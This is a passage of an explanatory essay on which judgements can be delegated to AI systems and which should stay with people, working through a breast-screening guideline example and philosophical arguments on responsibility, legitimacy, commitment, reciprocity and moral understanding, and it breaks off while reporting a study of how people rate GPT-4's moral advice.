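# Which judgements can be delegated to AI and which should stay with people: contested values, expert disputes and final authority

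## What does it mean to delegate a judgement, or to keep one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft, summarise, review and recommend in publishing, medicine, law and government. Many are built on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They write by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers train them further to follow instructions and connect them to search engines and other software, so that they can answer questions and carry out long tasks.

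Publishers, courts, professional bodies and lawmakers have made rules, many of which keep three things for people: value judgements on which people disagree, the settling of disputes between experts, and the final decision. Delegating means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise handle. Keeping a judgement is harder to define, because a person can formally approve a decision that a machine in effect made, or can control a decision closely while leaving all the searching and counting to a machine. These two cases are especially hard to tell apart in AI-assisted content, meaning text or other material that an AI system helped to research, draft, edit or review, because the finished page does not show who made which choice.

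### An example: when should breast screening start?

Suppose a national health body uses an AI system at every stage of producing a guideline on the age at which women should start regular breast screening. Mammograms (X-rays of the breast) find some cancers early enough to save lives, but they also produce false alarms, in which a woman has more scans or a biopsy and turns out not to have cancer. Breast cancer is rarer in younger women, so screening them prevents fewer deaths per woman screened but still produces false alarms. Countries with screening programmes have chosen different starting ages, mostly between 40 and 50.

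| Step | What the work consists of | Why a person might have to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding the relevant trials and other studies | To say which outcomes matter: deaths only, or also anxiety and needless treatment |
| Selection of studies | Applying written rules about which studies count | To rule on borderline cases, such as an old trial that used outdated machines |
| Data extraction | Copying the numbers out of each study | To check a sample against the originals |
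| Summary | Combining the results and putting them into plain words | To check the emphasis: a fall from 5 deaths to 4 per 1,000 women is also a fall of 20% |
| Weighing | Setting fewer deaths against more false alarms | To say how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death |
| Settling a split | Two experts on the panel have read the same evidence, and one favours 40, the other 50 | To adjudicate, that is, to settle the disagreement by a further decision |
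| Approval | A named official signs and the guideline takes effect | To refuse if necessary, and to answer for the result |

People matter in the earlier rows as well as the last three. If nobody tells the system to look for studies of anxiety after a false alarm, the panel that later weighs the benefits and harms will have no evidence about that anxiety. People disagree about whether such choices can be removed from the factual work.

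### Degrees of delegation

At any of these steps, the health body can give the AI more or less control. It can have the AI only gather material for the panel, such as studies and a table of figures. It can have the AI draft a recommendation, such as "start at 45", which the panel is free to override. It can let the AI decide subject to review, so that 45 becomes the official age unless someone objects within, say, thirty days. Or it can let the AI decide alone, publishing the guideline and revising it whenever a new trial appears.

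A recommendation differs from a decision under review in what happens when people do nothing. If the panel ignores a recommendation, no guideline is issued, whereas a guideline that is under review takes effect unless the panel acts. This difference matters because busy people often do nothing, yet the two arrangements can look identical on an organisation chart. Both are forms of human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person can watch, correct or stop an AI system. A system that decides alone may also be under a kind of oversight if someone can switch it off, although nobody then looks at the particular decision.

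Engineers faced this problem long before language models. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. A widely used scale described the degree of automation in ten levels, from a fully manual system to one that keeps the human out altogether. At one of the middle levels, the computer acts on its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

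A single scale is awkward for a job with several parts, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The health body might automate the search almost completely, have the AI write the summary with a person checking it, keep the weighing for the panel, and let software publish the signed text. There is then no single answer to how much of the guideline the AI did. More automation of one function also doesn't have to mean less human control overall. An automated search that covers ten times as many studies, with a link to each, may help the panel check the conclusion.

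Still, handing over the early functions has a drawback. Automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A panel member who used to read forty papers and now reads a four-page summary has a different job, and may be worse at noticing what the summary leaves out. The scheme also fits the guideline imperfectly, because selecting studies is partly acquisition and partly analysis. Two experts may disagree about the analysis (is this trial any good?) or the choice (how bad is a false alarm?), and the type of disagreement matters a good deal for who ought to settle it.

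### Factual judgements and value judgements

A factual judgement is about how things are, and evidence can in principle show it to be wrong. A value judgement is about what matters, what is right or which loss is worse, and facts alone do not settle it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that starting screening at 40 instead of 50 prevents one death and causes 400 false alarms for every 1,000 women. Whether those figures are correct is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer. Whether preventing one death justifies 400 false alarms is a value question, which a larger trial could not answer. Many value judgements are uncontroversial, such as the judgement that fewer deaths are better. A value judgement is contested when informed, reasonable people continue to disagree about it, as they probably would about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one death.

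Medical software has already made judgements of this kind. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted chemotherapy regimens into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". One regimen may offer a longer life and another a more comfortable one, so ranking them presupposes a view about which matters more. The paper proposes, as a condition, that the system's output should be justifiable to the patient, and does not conclude that AI must be kept out of such decisions. It argues that the condition would still matter if AI were confined to medical facts, because users may need to understand why even a purely factual output meets the relevant standards.

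How anyone can check an AI's judgement also depends on whether the standard for it is clear or fuzzy, a distinction the philosopher James Moor drew in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). A bet on a horse has a clear standard, because the horse either wins or doesn't. After enough races the bettor has a record, and if the record is good, it hardly matters whether the bettor can explain it. Choosing a career and grading students' work have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so an assessor has to look at the professor's reasons for them.

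Moor thought that computers could be assessed in this way too, and pointed to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could show a physician how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to treat as a score because the experts sometimes disagreed about which therapy was correct. Their disagreement need not have been about values, since people who want the same thing for a patient can still interpret an infection differently.

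When the AI extracts data for the guideline, the health body can check the numbers in the table against the studies, count the errors and decide whether the AI is good enough. The panel has no such record against which to check the starting age. It can read the AI's reasons, but even excellent reasons need not persuade someone who minds false alarms more.

### Signing and deciding

Sign-off is a named person's approval, without which a text or decision does not take effect. Final authority is the power to make a decision that stands unless a higher body overturns it. The two are easy to confuse because the same person often holds both. Suppose the director of the health body receives an 80-page guideline an hour before the deadline, with no time to read the studies and no staff to redo the analysis. The director signs it, though formally the director could have refused. But if asked who chose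 45, an honest director would name the panel, or the AI if the panel had merely passed its draft along.

Moor distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it includes investigating and evaluating the options. The director decided only in the narrow sense. Bergstra (2011), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, similarly distinguishes decision taking, the act itself, from decision making, a wider process that always includes that act. Decision taking produces an outcome, a piece of storable information such as a plan or a command, which its audience is then supposed to put into effect. Here the outcome is "45", and the audience is the clinics that send out the invitations.

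According to *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), software agents often choose from menus of alternatives, but a decision taker also needs a role that makes its decisions count for other agents. On this account, it is hard to imagine an artificial agent with that authority unless it impersonates a human who has it. When a person signs an AI's draft without reading it, the result is close to such impersonation. The paper treats decision taking as an advanced but not impossible feature for software.

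Moor saw less of an obstacle. He distinguished the ability to decide well from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to make them, which comes from an election under the constitution. People confer such power, and Moor thought they could confer it on a computer. The health body's AI therefore doesn't gain the right to set the screening age by being competent, and the director can hold that right without being competent to use it. To keep the judgement in more than name, the director needs the power to refuse the AI's draft and enough understanding of the evidence to know when to refuse it. The law has had to address how much understanding is enough.

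### Weizenbaum, Moor and the IBM slide

People have argued over what to delegate to computers for about as long as chatbots have existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation and, in one version, replied much as a psychiatrist might. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) recounts that some of his colleagues asked for privacy so that they could confide in it, and that psychiatrists began to suggest using such programs with real patients. Weizenbaum responded in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He accepted that people may properly delegate keeping an aeroplane on course to an automatic pilot. He also granted that a program to interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles was technically feasible, but he treated whether it was appropriate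 to delegate that job as a separate question.

Summaries of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* often present its thesis as a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short account of the same title, deciding is a computational activity that someone can ultimately program, whereas choice is the product of judgement and makes us human. The passages from the book that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation* contrast judgement with calculation, the two words of its subtitle. Writers also use "deciding" and "choosing" differently, and the software agents of *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* choose without deciding. It is safer to ask what each writer thinks the machine lacks. For Weizenbaum it was wisdom and compassion, and in the later paper it is a recognised role.

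Weizenbaum gave two reasons for restraint in delegating judgements to computers. The first was that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This reason would lapse if somebody found a way to make them wise. The second was that some acts of thought belong to humans however intelligent machines become. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer might even reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a clinic, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so better results could not meet this objection.

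Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A computer will never have a bacterial infection but may still be very good at treating one, just as a foreign physician may know more about an illness than anyone where it has broken out. This is a fair answer to the claim that a machine must judge badly because it is an outsider to human life, but a weaker answer to Weizenbaum's ethical claim, which already allowed that the machine might be right.

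Moor then rejected three tempting general rules. The first would forbid computers any decision that humans want to make themselves, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, there would be a powerful moral case for letting it decide. The second would forbid computers any decision that humans make more competently, but some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it may be worth a loss of skill. The third, which seemed the most reasonable, would require that humans always be able to override the machine. But if computers drove cars more safely than people do, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive argument for removing the override.

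Moor kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. The screening guideline suggests that it might restrict them more. To pick an age, the panel has to rank saving lives against sparing people distress, even though it changes neither goal, and public bodies often make such rankings.

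The best-known slogan in the debate is that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. People usually credit it to an IBM training slide of 1979, but its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to a Twitter post of February 2017, apparently the first time anyone had shared the image online. The page reportedly came from the work papers of someone's father, and the person who posted it said that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and could not find it. IBM has since quoted the line on its website as coming from a 1979 training manual, but that is weak evidence if the company has no copy. The stated source may well be genuine, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive, but the date depends on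 one person's recollection.

Similar statements are better documented. In *Motto Origin*, a post to a mailing list on word and phrase histories, mr_peter_morris (2025) traced the slogan "Machines should work. People should think." to an IBM advertisement that appears to date from 1967. Moor published the sentence "One cannot sue a computer" in 1979.

The slide's conclusion does not follow from its premise alone. A firm cannot hold a spreadsheet accountable either, so it holds the manager who relied on the spreadsheet accountable. Moor started from much the same premise but concluded that, because a computer bears no legal or moral responsibility, the people who use it have a continuing duty to ask what it is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why it is better to use it here than a person. Moor worried that economic pressure would discourage people from asking.

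## Why should contested value judgements stay with people?

Current arguments for keeping contested value judgements with people fall into two groups, much like Weizenbaum's two reasons for restraint. Some are based on what AI systems do badly, so they would no longer apply to a better system. Others are based on what people owe one another, which doesn't depend on how well the software works.

One way to sort the arguments is to ask whether each would still hold if the AI judged as well as the best human. When values are contested, there may be no correct answer for the AI to find, so this perfect-accuracy test assumes instead that the AI is as well informed, fair and perceptive about what matters as the wisest person anyone could appoint to the screening panel. An argument that passes the test may still be unsound, but building a better model won't answer it.

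### Responsibility

One long-standing worry is the responsibility gap: someone suffers harm, and there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. As an argument against delegation, it runs:

1. If a decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
2. People are responsible only for what they can control.
3. Nobody fully controls what a learning machine decides, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
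4. Therefore people should not leave decisions that may wrong someone to a learning machine.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, supplied the premises about control. With ordinary machines, either the user or the maker is responsible for harm. A person who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division breaks down when a machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagined an office lift that learns the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The error is also not a simple defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

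Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and concluded that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took a stricter view of autonomous weapons, concluding that using them would be unethical because respect for an enemy requires that someone answer for each death. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the buyers that this could happen, and once the machine learns from its own experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft might be held responsible, as an artillery officer is for a shell that lands off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish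 the officer. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Sparrow compared such a machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully and too immature to be responsible.

Giving a human the final decision doesn't clearly close the responsibility gap. Sparrow asked whether a fighter pilot is still responsible after firing at an icon that software wrongly marked as hostile. The screening panel is in a similar position when it votes based on an AI's four-page summary. Having an expert confirm every output would help, but Matthias pointed out that the developers of one program for diagnosing lung cancer intended it for places where no expert was available.

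Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma: either responsibility leads back to people, so there is no gap, or it leads back to nobody, in which case there was never a suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI causes no gap.

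Tigard is persuasive about cases where responsibility can be traced to people. These probably include most present uses of AI, because organisations choose to deploy a system and can supervise it much as they supervise staff. Tigard's answer for the other cases is less satisfying, because an injured person may want more than someone to blame. According to Danaher, a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles separated five possible gaps: there may be nobody to explain the harm in public, to take the blame, to pay for it, to be obliged to prevent it, or to cultivate a readiness to take responsibility. A compensation fund could pay a woman harmed by needless surgery, but it couldn't explain to her why the health body thought the risk worth taking.

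Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a practical way to close the gap: a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check" for whatever the machine does. The director of the health body could do this for an AI's guideline. This seems fair only if the director was free to refuse the system, because otherwise the institution has merely appointed someone to blame.

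Danaher replies that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Imagine a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. On Danaher's view, either choice leaves a moral stain, because the patient who dies also had a claim to be saved. People cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that nothing tragic happened, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with it. Passing it to a machine may spare a person that burden with less moral harm than passing it to a colleague. The argument is most plausible for urgent choices that exhausted staff face repeatedly, and least plausible for a guideline, which a panel makes over months and has to defend to the public.

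### Legitimacy

A public body can reach a wise decision that it had no right to make. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, published in 2016, Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government by algorithm, and argued that legitimate public decisions must leave room for people to take part in them and to understand them. Opaque software threatens both. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that people who exercise power through computational systems need proper authority to do so, and that they owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the individuals whom a decision affects. Together these ideas give the following argument:

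1. A public decision about contested values binds people who reasonably disagree with it.
2. It is legitimate only if those people had a fair part in authorising it and can learn the reasons for it.
3. The quality of an AI's verdict provides neither the authority nor the reasons.
4. Therefore such decisions belong with the public and its representatives.

US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Caputo sorts administrative decisions into three types. Some apply fixed criteria to many cases, such as disability benefit claims, and AI could help a great deal with these. Others set technical rules from complicated evidence, which AI could at least make easier to read. The third type involves prominent trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree even when scientists agree, such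 as how much drug safety to give up so that patients get drugs sooner. Caputo argues that these trade-offs require "democratic legitimation that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply". If an AI appears to resolve them, a choice about values looks like a calculation, which Caputo calls "values laundering".

Caputo would still use AI to show the options in these trade-offs and who would gain or lose from each. For the screening panel, that might mean a page listing the deaths prevented and false alarms caused by starting screening at 40, 45 or 50, with no recommendation. The boundaries between the types are not very firm, though. Caputo counts air-quality standards as technical rules, but setting one also requires a value judgement about how much cost a given reduction in risk is worth.

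The main objection to the argument from legitimacy is that it applies almost as much to human experts as to machines. Caputo grants that agencies often settle value-laden trade-offs without clear authority from Congress, and notes that scientific advice to governments has also been accused of laundering values. A panel of unelected clinicians that chooses 45 isn't obviously more democratic than an AI that chooses 45. Moor points out that people confer the power to decide, and a parliament that can authorise the panel could presumably authorise the AI too.

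A defender can answer that authorisation has to continue after the vote, so citizens must understand enough of what the AI is doing to withdraw their consent. This is a good answer, but putting a human in charge doesn't guarantee that understanding either. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended a protection that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. The majority reasoned that when one elected person is in charge, the public knows whom to blame. Caputo doubts that the public can follow everything the bureaucracy does in the president's name. Changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and the agency's explanation ran to 200 pages. An AI that helped citizens question that explanation might do more for legitimacy than having another official approve the rule.

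### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some choices have no best option. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies this idea to AI with the example of someone choosing between becoming a musician and becoming an accountant. Suppose that only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Music offers more pleasure, accountancy offers more security, and after careful thought neither job seems better overall.

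One might conclude that the jobs are equally good, but a small change suggests otherwise. Add $500 a year to the accountant's salary. The new accounting job is better than the old one, yet the person may still not think it better than music. If the original jobs had been exactly equal, even a small improvement should have tipped the balance. Chang therefore adds a fourth relation to better, worse and equal, and describes such options as "on a par". Kozlovski's argument against delegation is then:

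1. In a hard choice the options are on a par, so no amount of analysis will reveal a best one.
2. A person can still choose rationally by committing to one of the values, for instance by becoming someone who puts art before security.
3. An AI that picks for the person takes away this power to shape who they are.
4. Therefore people should make hard choices themselves.

This approach explains why high stakes and personal subject matter are poor tests of which decisions should stay with people. Kozlovski observes that people already let software trade stocks and decide on loans, where the stakes are high. And a rule that delegated all impersonal decisions would include whether a health service should favour the patients who are worst off or those who would benefit most, a question that may have no correct answer.

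By this argument, starting breast screening at 40 and starting at 50 may be on a par. If the panel improved the plan to start at 50 so that it caused one fewer false alarm per 1,000 women, a member who was torn between the two ages would probably still be torn.

But the fact that the member is still torn doesn't prove parity. Someone who holds a suitcase in each hand and can't tell which is heavier will still be unsure after adding a sock to one of them, even though one suitcase is heavier. The panel may likewise not know the right answer, or the comparison may be vague. If there is a right answer that people can't detect, a more perceptive AI could be very useful. Kozlovski and Chang have to show that hard choices have no such undetected answer, and philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

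The argument also fits private life better than public decisions. The musician will live the life they commit to, whereas the panel commits other people, many of whom would have chosen differently. The idea of commitment may therefore favour inviting every woman to screening at 40, explaining the trade-off and letting her decide. Once someone has committed, much of the remaining work can be delegated. If a woman has decided to accept many false alarms for a small reduction in her risk of dying, an AI can work out what screening schedule follows.

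Kozlovski and Danaher describe similar situations, but Kozlovski sees them as chances for people to decide how their own story continues, and Danaher sees them as burdens people may be glad to hand over. Both can be right, because few people want a machine to choose their career, while a doctor might reasonably want one to choose which patient gets the last ventilator.

### Reciprocity

In a criminal trial, jurors judge someone whose place they might one day occupy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and think it gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They do not claim that juries came into existence for this reason, only that it explains some central features of the jury and is among the best reasons to preserve it. Their argument comes down to this:

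1. In a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, because this makes judgement a form of self-rule.
2. An AI is never open to being judged in that way.
3. Therefore an AI should not judge people, at least where the judgement can cost them their freedom.

On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that the argument would stand even if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense. They also think role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and they consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Software can be programmed to shorten sentences, so their point must be that a shorter sentence is merciful only when it comes from someone who could have insisted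 on the full one and who recognises something of themselves in the offender.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, and that AI judges might serve those ends by different means. For example, if human judges need to feel vulnerable to restrain their own cruelty, careful testing might restrain an AI just as well. Role-reversibility could then be necessary only while the judges are human.

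The strength of this reply depends on whether standing on equal terms with one's judge matters in itself. A defendant may value it for itself, just as people value an apology from the person who wronged them more than an identical letter from an insurance company. But real courts and committees achieve this equality only partly. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction for unpaid rent, and a man on the screening panel will not be invited for routine mammograms. The argument is strongest for juries and weakens as the judgement becomes more general.

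### Moral understanding

People readily trust experts about the weather or a drug's side effects, but many are uneasy about trusting them on right and wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills explains this unease by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who decides that eating meat is wrong purely because a reliable friend says so may know that it is wrong, but can't explain why or work out what follows in a slightly different case. Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, has emphasised that people can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but have no comparable independent check on who is reliable about morals.

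Scott Robbins makes a related objection to machines that evaluate. A developer can test whether software recognises a face, but a label such as "suspicious" or "good applicant" has only what Moor called a fuzzy standard. The combined argument is:

1. People who decide a moral question for others should understand the reasons for their decision.
2. Accepting an AI's verdict on trust does not give them that understanding.
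3. They also cannot establish that the AI deserves their trust by checking its verdicts against the facts.
4. Therefore they should work the question out themselves.

The most promising reply is that an AI can give reasons along with its verdict. If it points out that the panel has counted deaths but ignored women who stop attending after a false alarm, the members can see for themselves why that matters. They then understand more, as they would after talking to a thoughtful colleague. Deferring can also be sensible in itself. For example, someone who knows that anger is distorting their view of an ex-husband or a rival does well to trust a calmer friend.

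Nobody can independently check the moral record of the ethicist on the panel either, so this problem is not unique to machines. The argument does rule out a panel that adopts "45" because the AI recommended it and could give no other reason if a woman of 42 asked why she must wait.

### Concentration

The last argument is that one model's bias can affect a very large number of cases. Suppose thousands of newspapers and publishers ask the same AI system whether a passage is too offensive to print. Each answer might be defensible, but any kind of passage the system tended to reject would disappear from all of those publications at once.

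1. Informed, reasonable people reach different answers about contested values.
2. When many people decide, many of these answers affect what happens.
3. When one model decides, a single set of priorities governs every case, and whoever trains the model gains power over all of them.
4. Therefore these decisions should remain spread among many people.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses a related worry. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, requires large amounts of data and computing, so the organisations most likely to adopt it are governments and large companies, which already have more power than the people they deal with. Huq also sees some advantage in human decision-makers who can apply an open-ended standard in a new way, so that the law develops. The kind of machine-learning tool Huq had in mind needs its goals fully specified in advance.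 That contrast is weaker now because a language model can follow a loosely worded instruction, although it has to fill the gaps by some standard of its own.

Human institutions also apply single value judgements to many people. A national screening guideline applies one trade-off to millions of women, and a supreme court binds every court beneath it. This uniformity is often deliberate, because people in the same situation have a claim to the same treatment. The stronger objection is therefore to uniformity that nobody chose, or that a company can change for everyone by updating its software, rather than to uniformity itself. Possible remedies include using several models, or having each health body or publisher state its own priorities, though models from different companies may still have similar values if they learned from similar text.

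### The case for a better machine

All these arguments compare AI with people, and it is easy to think only of people at their best. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported what happened when 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont considered identical case files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years and a fine of $65,000. Some of that spread may reflect reasonable disagreement, which the argument from concentration is meant to protect, but it also means that a defendant could receive a much harsher sentence because of which judge heard the case.

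Huq argues that the usual justifications fail for giving people a right to a human decision when the state wishes to benefit or coerce them. One justification is that humans are more accurate. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost the chance of federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and only a conscientious official caught the mistake. But when the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, under pressure from residents, and went back to relying on human judgement, it found far fewer of them.

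Another justification is that people deserve reasoned decisions. Huq answers that machine decisions already involve human reasoning, because designers choose the machine's goals, the information it considers and the data it learns from. On this view, human and machine decisions differ largely in when the human reasoning happens. This is a strong point, and it is a problem for anybody who hopes to protect value judgements by adding a person at the end of the process.

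Another objection is that algorithms treat people as members of a group. Huq takes this seriously when the state punishes past conduct, and uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its absent owner can guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend who sees the blue screen has a belief that depends on the actual screen. A court that convicted people on statistics alone would be like the absent owner, so behaving well would offer less protection and the law would deter less. But Huq replies that most government uses of machine learning make predictions instead of establishing what someone did, and that nothing prevents a machine from considering individual evidence.

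Huq's tentative alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq leaves most of the detail for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Machines may also spare people some humiliation. Huq mentions users who found a chatbot therapist easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same.

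Letting individuals appeal to a person might not help either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical grading system whose low marks are mostly right. If wealthy parents are the ones who complain, and human reviewers give in to them, the appeals will add errors. Examining how the tool performs across all its cases may work better.

Even so, Huq does not want machines to make decisions with an ethical or other normative element. In the same article, Huq saw no reason to think machine learning could make such decisions well, then or in the foreseeable future. Public law usually pursues several goals at once, and a system that optimises one of them, such as efficiency, cannot decide how to rank the rest. Huq therefore reaches the same practical conclusion as the six arguments, but Huq's reason would no longer hold if machines learned to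 weigh competing values. How far they have learned to do so since 2020 is an empirical question.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that the flaws in human decisions don't show that machines would decide better. They say automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes the decision itself. A parole board that receives a risk score, for instance, may stop asking whether a prisoner is sorry. They also argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't yet ready to handle and might never be. They add that people often review algorithms' output badly, so combining the two may not give the strengths of both. The objection about numbers applies less to language models, which can read a prisoner's letter, not just a risk score.

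### Applying the perfect-accuracy test

| Argument | Does it hold if the AI judges as well as the best human? | What it asks people to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Yes, though fewer people would suffer wrongs. Even a good decision may need someone to answer for it | A person who answers for the decision and was free to refuse it |
| Legitimacy | Yes. Judging well does not give anyone the authority to rule | The power to authorise the decision, to hear the reasons and to withdraw consent |
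| Commitment | Yes, if some options really are on a par, because even the best judge has no best option to find | The choice of which value comes first |
| Reciprocity | Yes. The AI still cannot stand in the defendant's place | The judging itself, especially in criminal trials |
| Moral understanding | Partly. Doubts about reliability go, but a bare verdict still leaves the people who adopt it without reasons | A grasp of the reasons |
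| Concentration | Mostly. One excellent judge would still crowd out other reasonable answers | A spread of decision-makers |
| Huq's technical limit on ethical decisions | No | Nothing, once a machine can weigh competing values well |

Most of the arguments for leaving contested value judgements to people hold up, but few of them require a human to do the weighing. A health body could adopt an AI's proposed age and still meet the demands of responsibility, legitimacy and understanding if the director answered for the decision, parliament had authorised the process and the panel could explain the choice. The argument from reciprocity is the clearest exception, because it concerns who does the judging. The argument from commitment is another, at least until someone has said which value comes first.

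The reasons that survive the test don't automatically outweigh everything else. Moor gives the example of cars that crash more often when people override them. Similarly, if an AI judge made far fewer unjust decisions than ordinary judges, insisting on a human judge for the sake of reciprocity would mean that more people suffered injustice. How much injustice to accept for the sake of reciprocity is itself a contested value judgement, which the test cannot settle.

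The test also relies on a contested judgement. To certify that an AI judges false alarms as well as the best human, someone has to decide which human judges them best, and people who disagree about false alarms will disagree about that too. Supposing that such an AI exists avoids the problem of checking its judgement, but in practice nobody could show a sceptical public that it did exist.

### Keeping only the choice of what to delegate

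Perhaps people can hand over value judgements, as long as they choose which ones. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene about a similar principle, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. Greene wondered what would count as breaking it, because people create AI and so have in some sense delegated everything it does. Greene suggested that people want "to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". For example, no one controlling a walking robot wants to approve every step, but a person should have agreed to let the robot place its own feet.

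For the screening guideline, this would mean that the health body decides once, in public, to let an AI set the starting age, and keeps the power to take the job back. That would answer much of the argument from legitimacy, and the body could accept responsibility for having chosen the system. It would not answer the argument from reciprocity, but that argument is weaker for guidelines anyway. The argument from commitment is harder to answer, because the body would have chosen an AI without itself choosing between fewer deaths and fewer false alarms.

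Greene also asked a practical question: "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee must not murder anyone or spend all of the company's money, because they share those assumptions. Such assumptions matter far more for an open-ended task than for controlling a robot's footsteps. If the health body told an AI to find the best age for screening, it would unintentionally leave the AI to decide whether anxiety counts as a harm and whether a death at 45 is worse than one at 75.

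Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn also interviewed, thought people were content with machine decisions that matched what they would have decided themselves with enough time, data and intelligence. They want to step in only where the machine's decision differs from theirs, and working out where that happens is an unsolved problem. The health body would face this problem at once. Even if it kept only the choice of what to delegate, it would need a list of the value judgements involved in setting a screening age, and if it asked the AI to draw up that list, it would have to know what the AI had left out.

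## How good is AI at moral judgement, and do people accept it?

Huq doubted that machine learning could make ethical decisions well. Experiments can test this doubt more directly than the other reasons for leaving such decisions to people. Some researchers ask people to rate a model's moral advice, and the ratings are usually high. Others reword a dilemma and check whether the model's answers stay consistent, and models do much worse on these tests.

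### Ratings of moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate answers about whether and why certain actions were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written half the answers and undergraduates the other half, but the raters did not know this. They tended to rate GPT-4's answers more highly.

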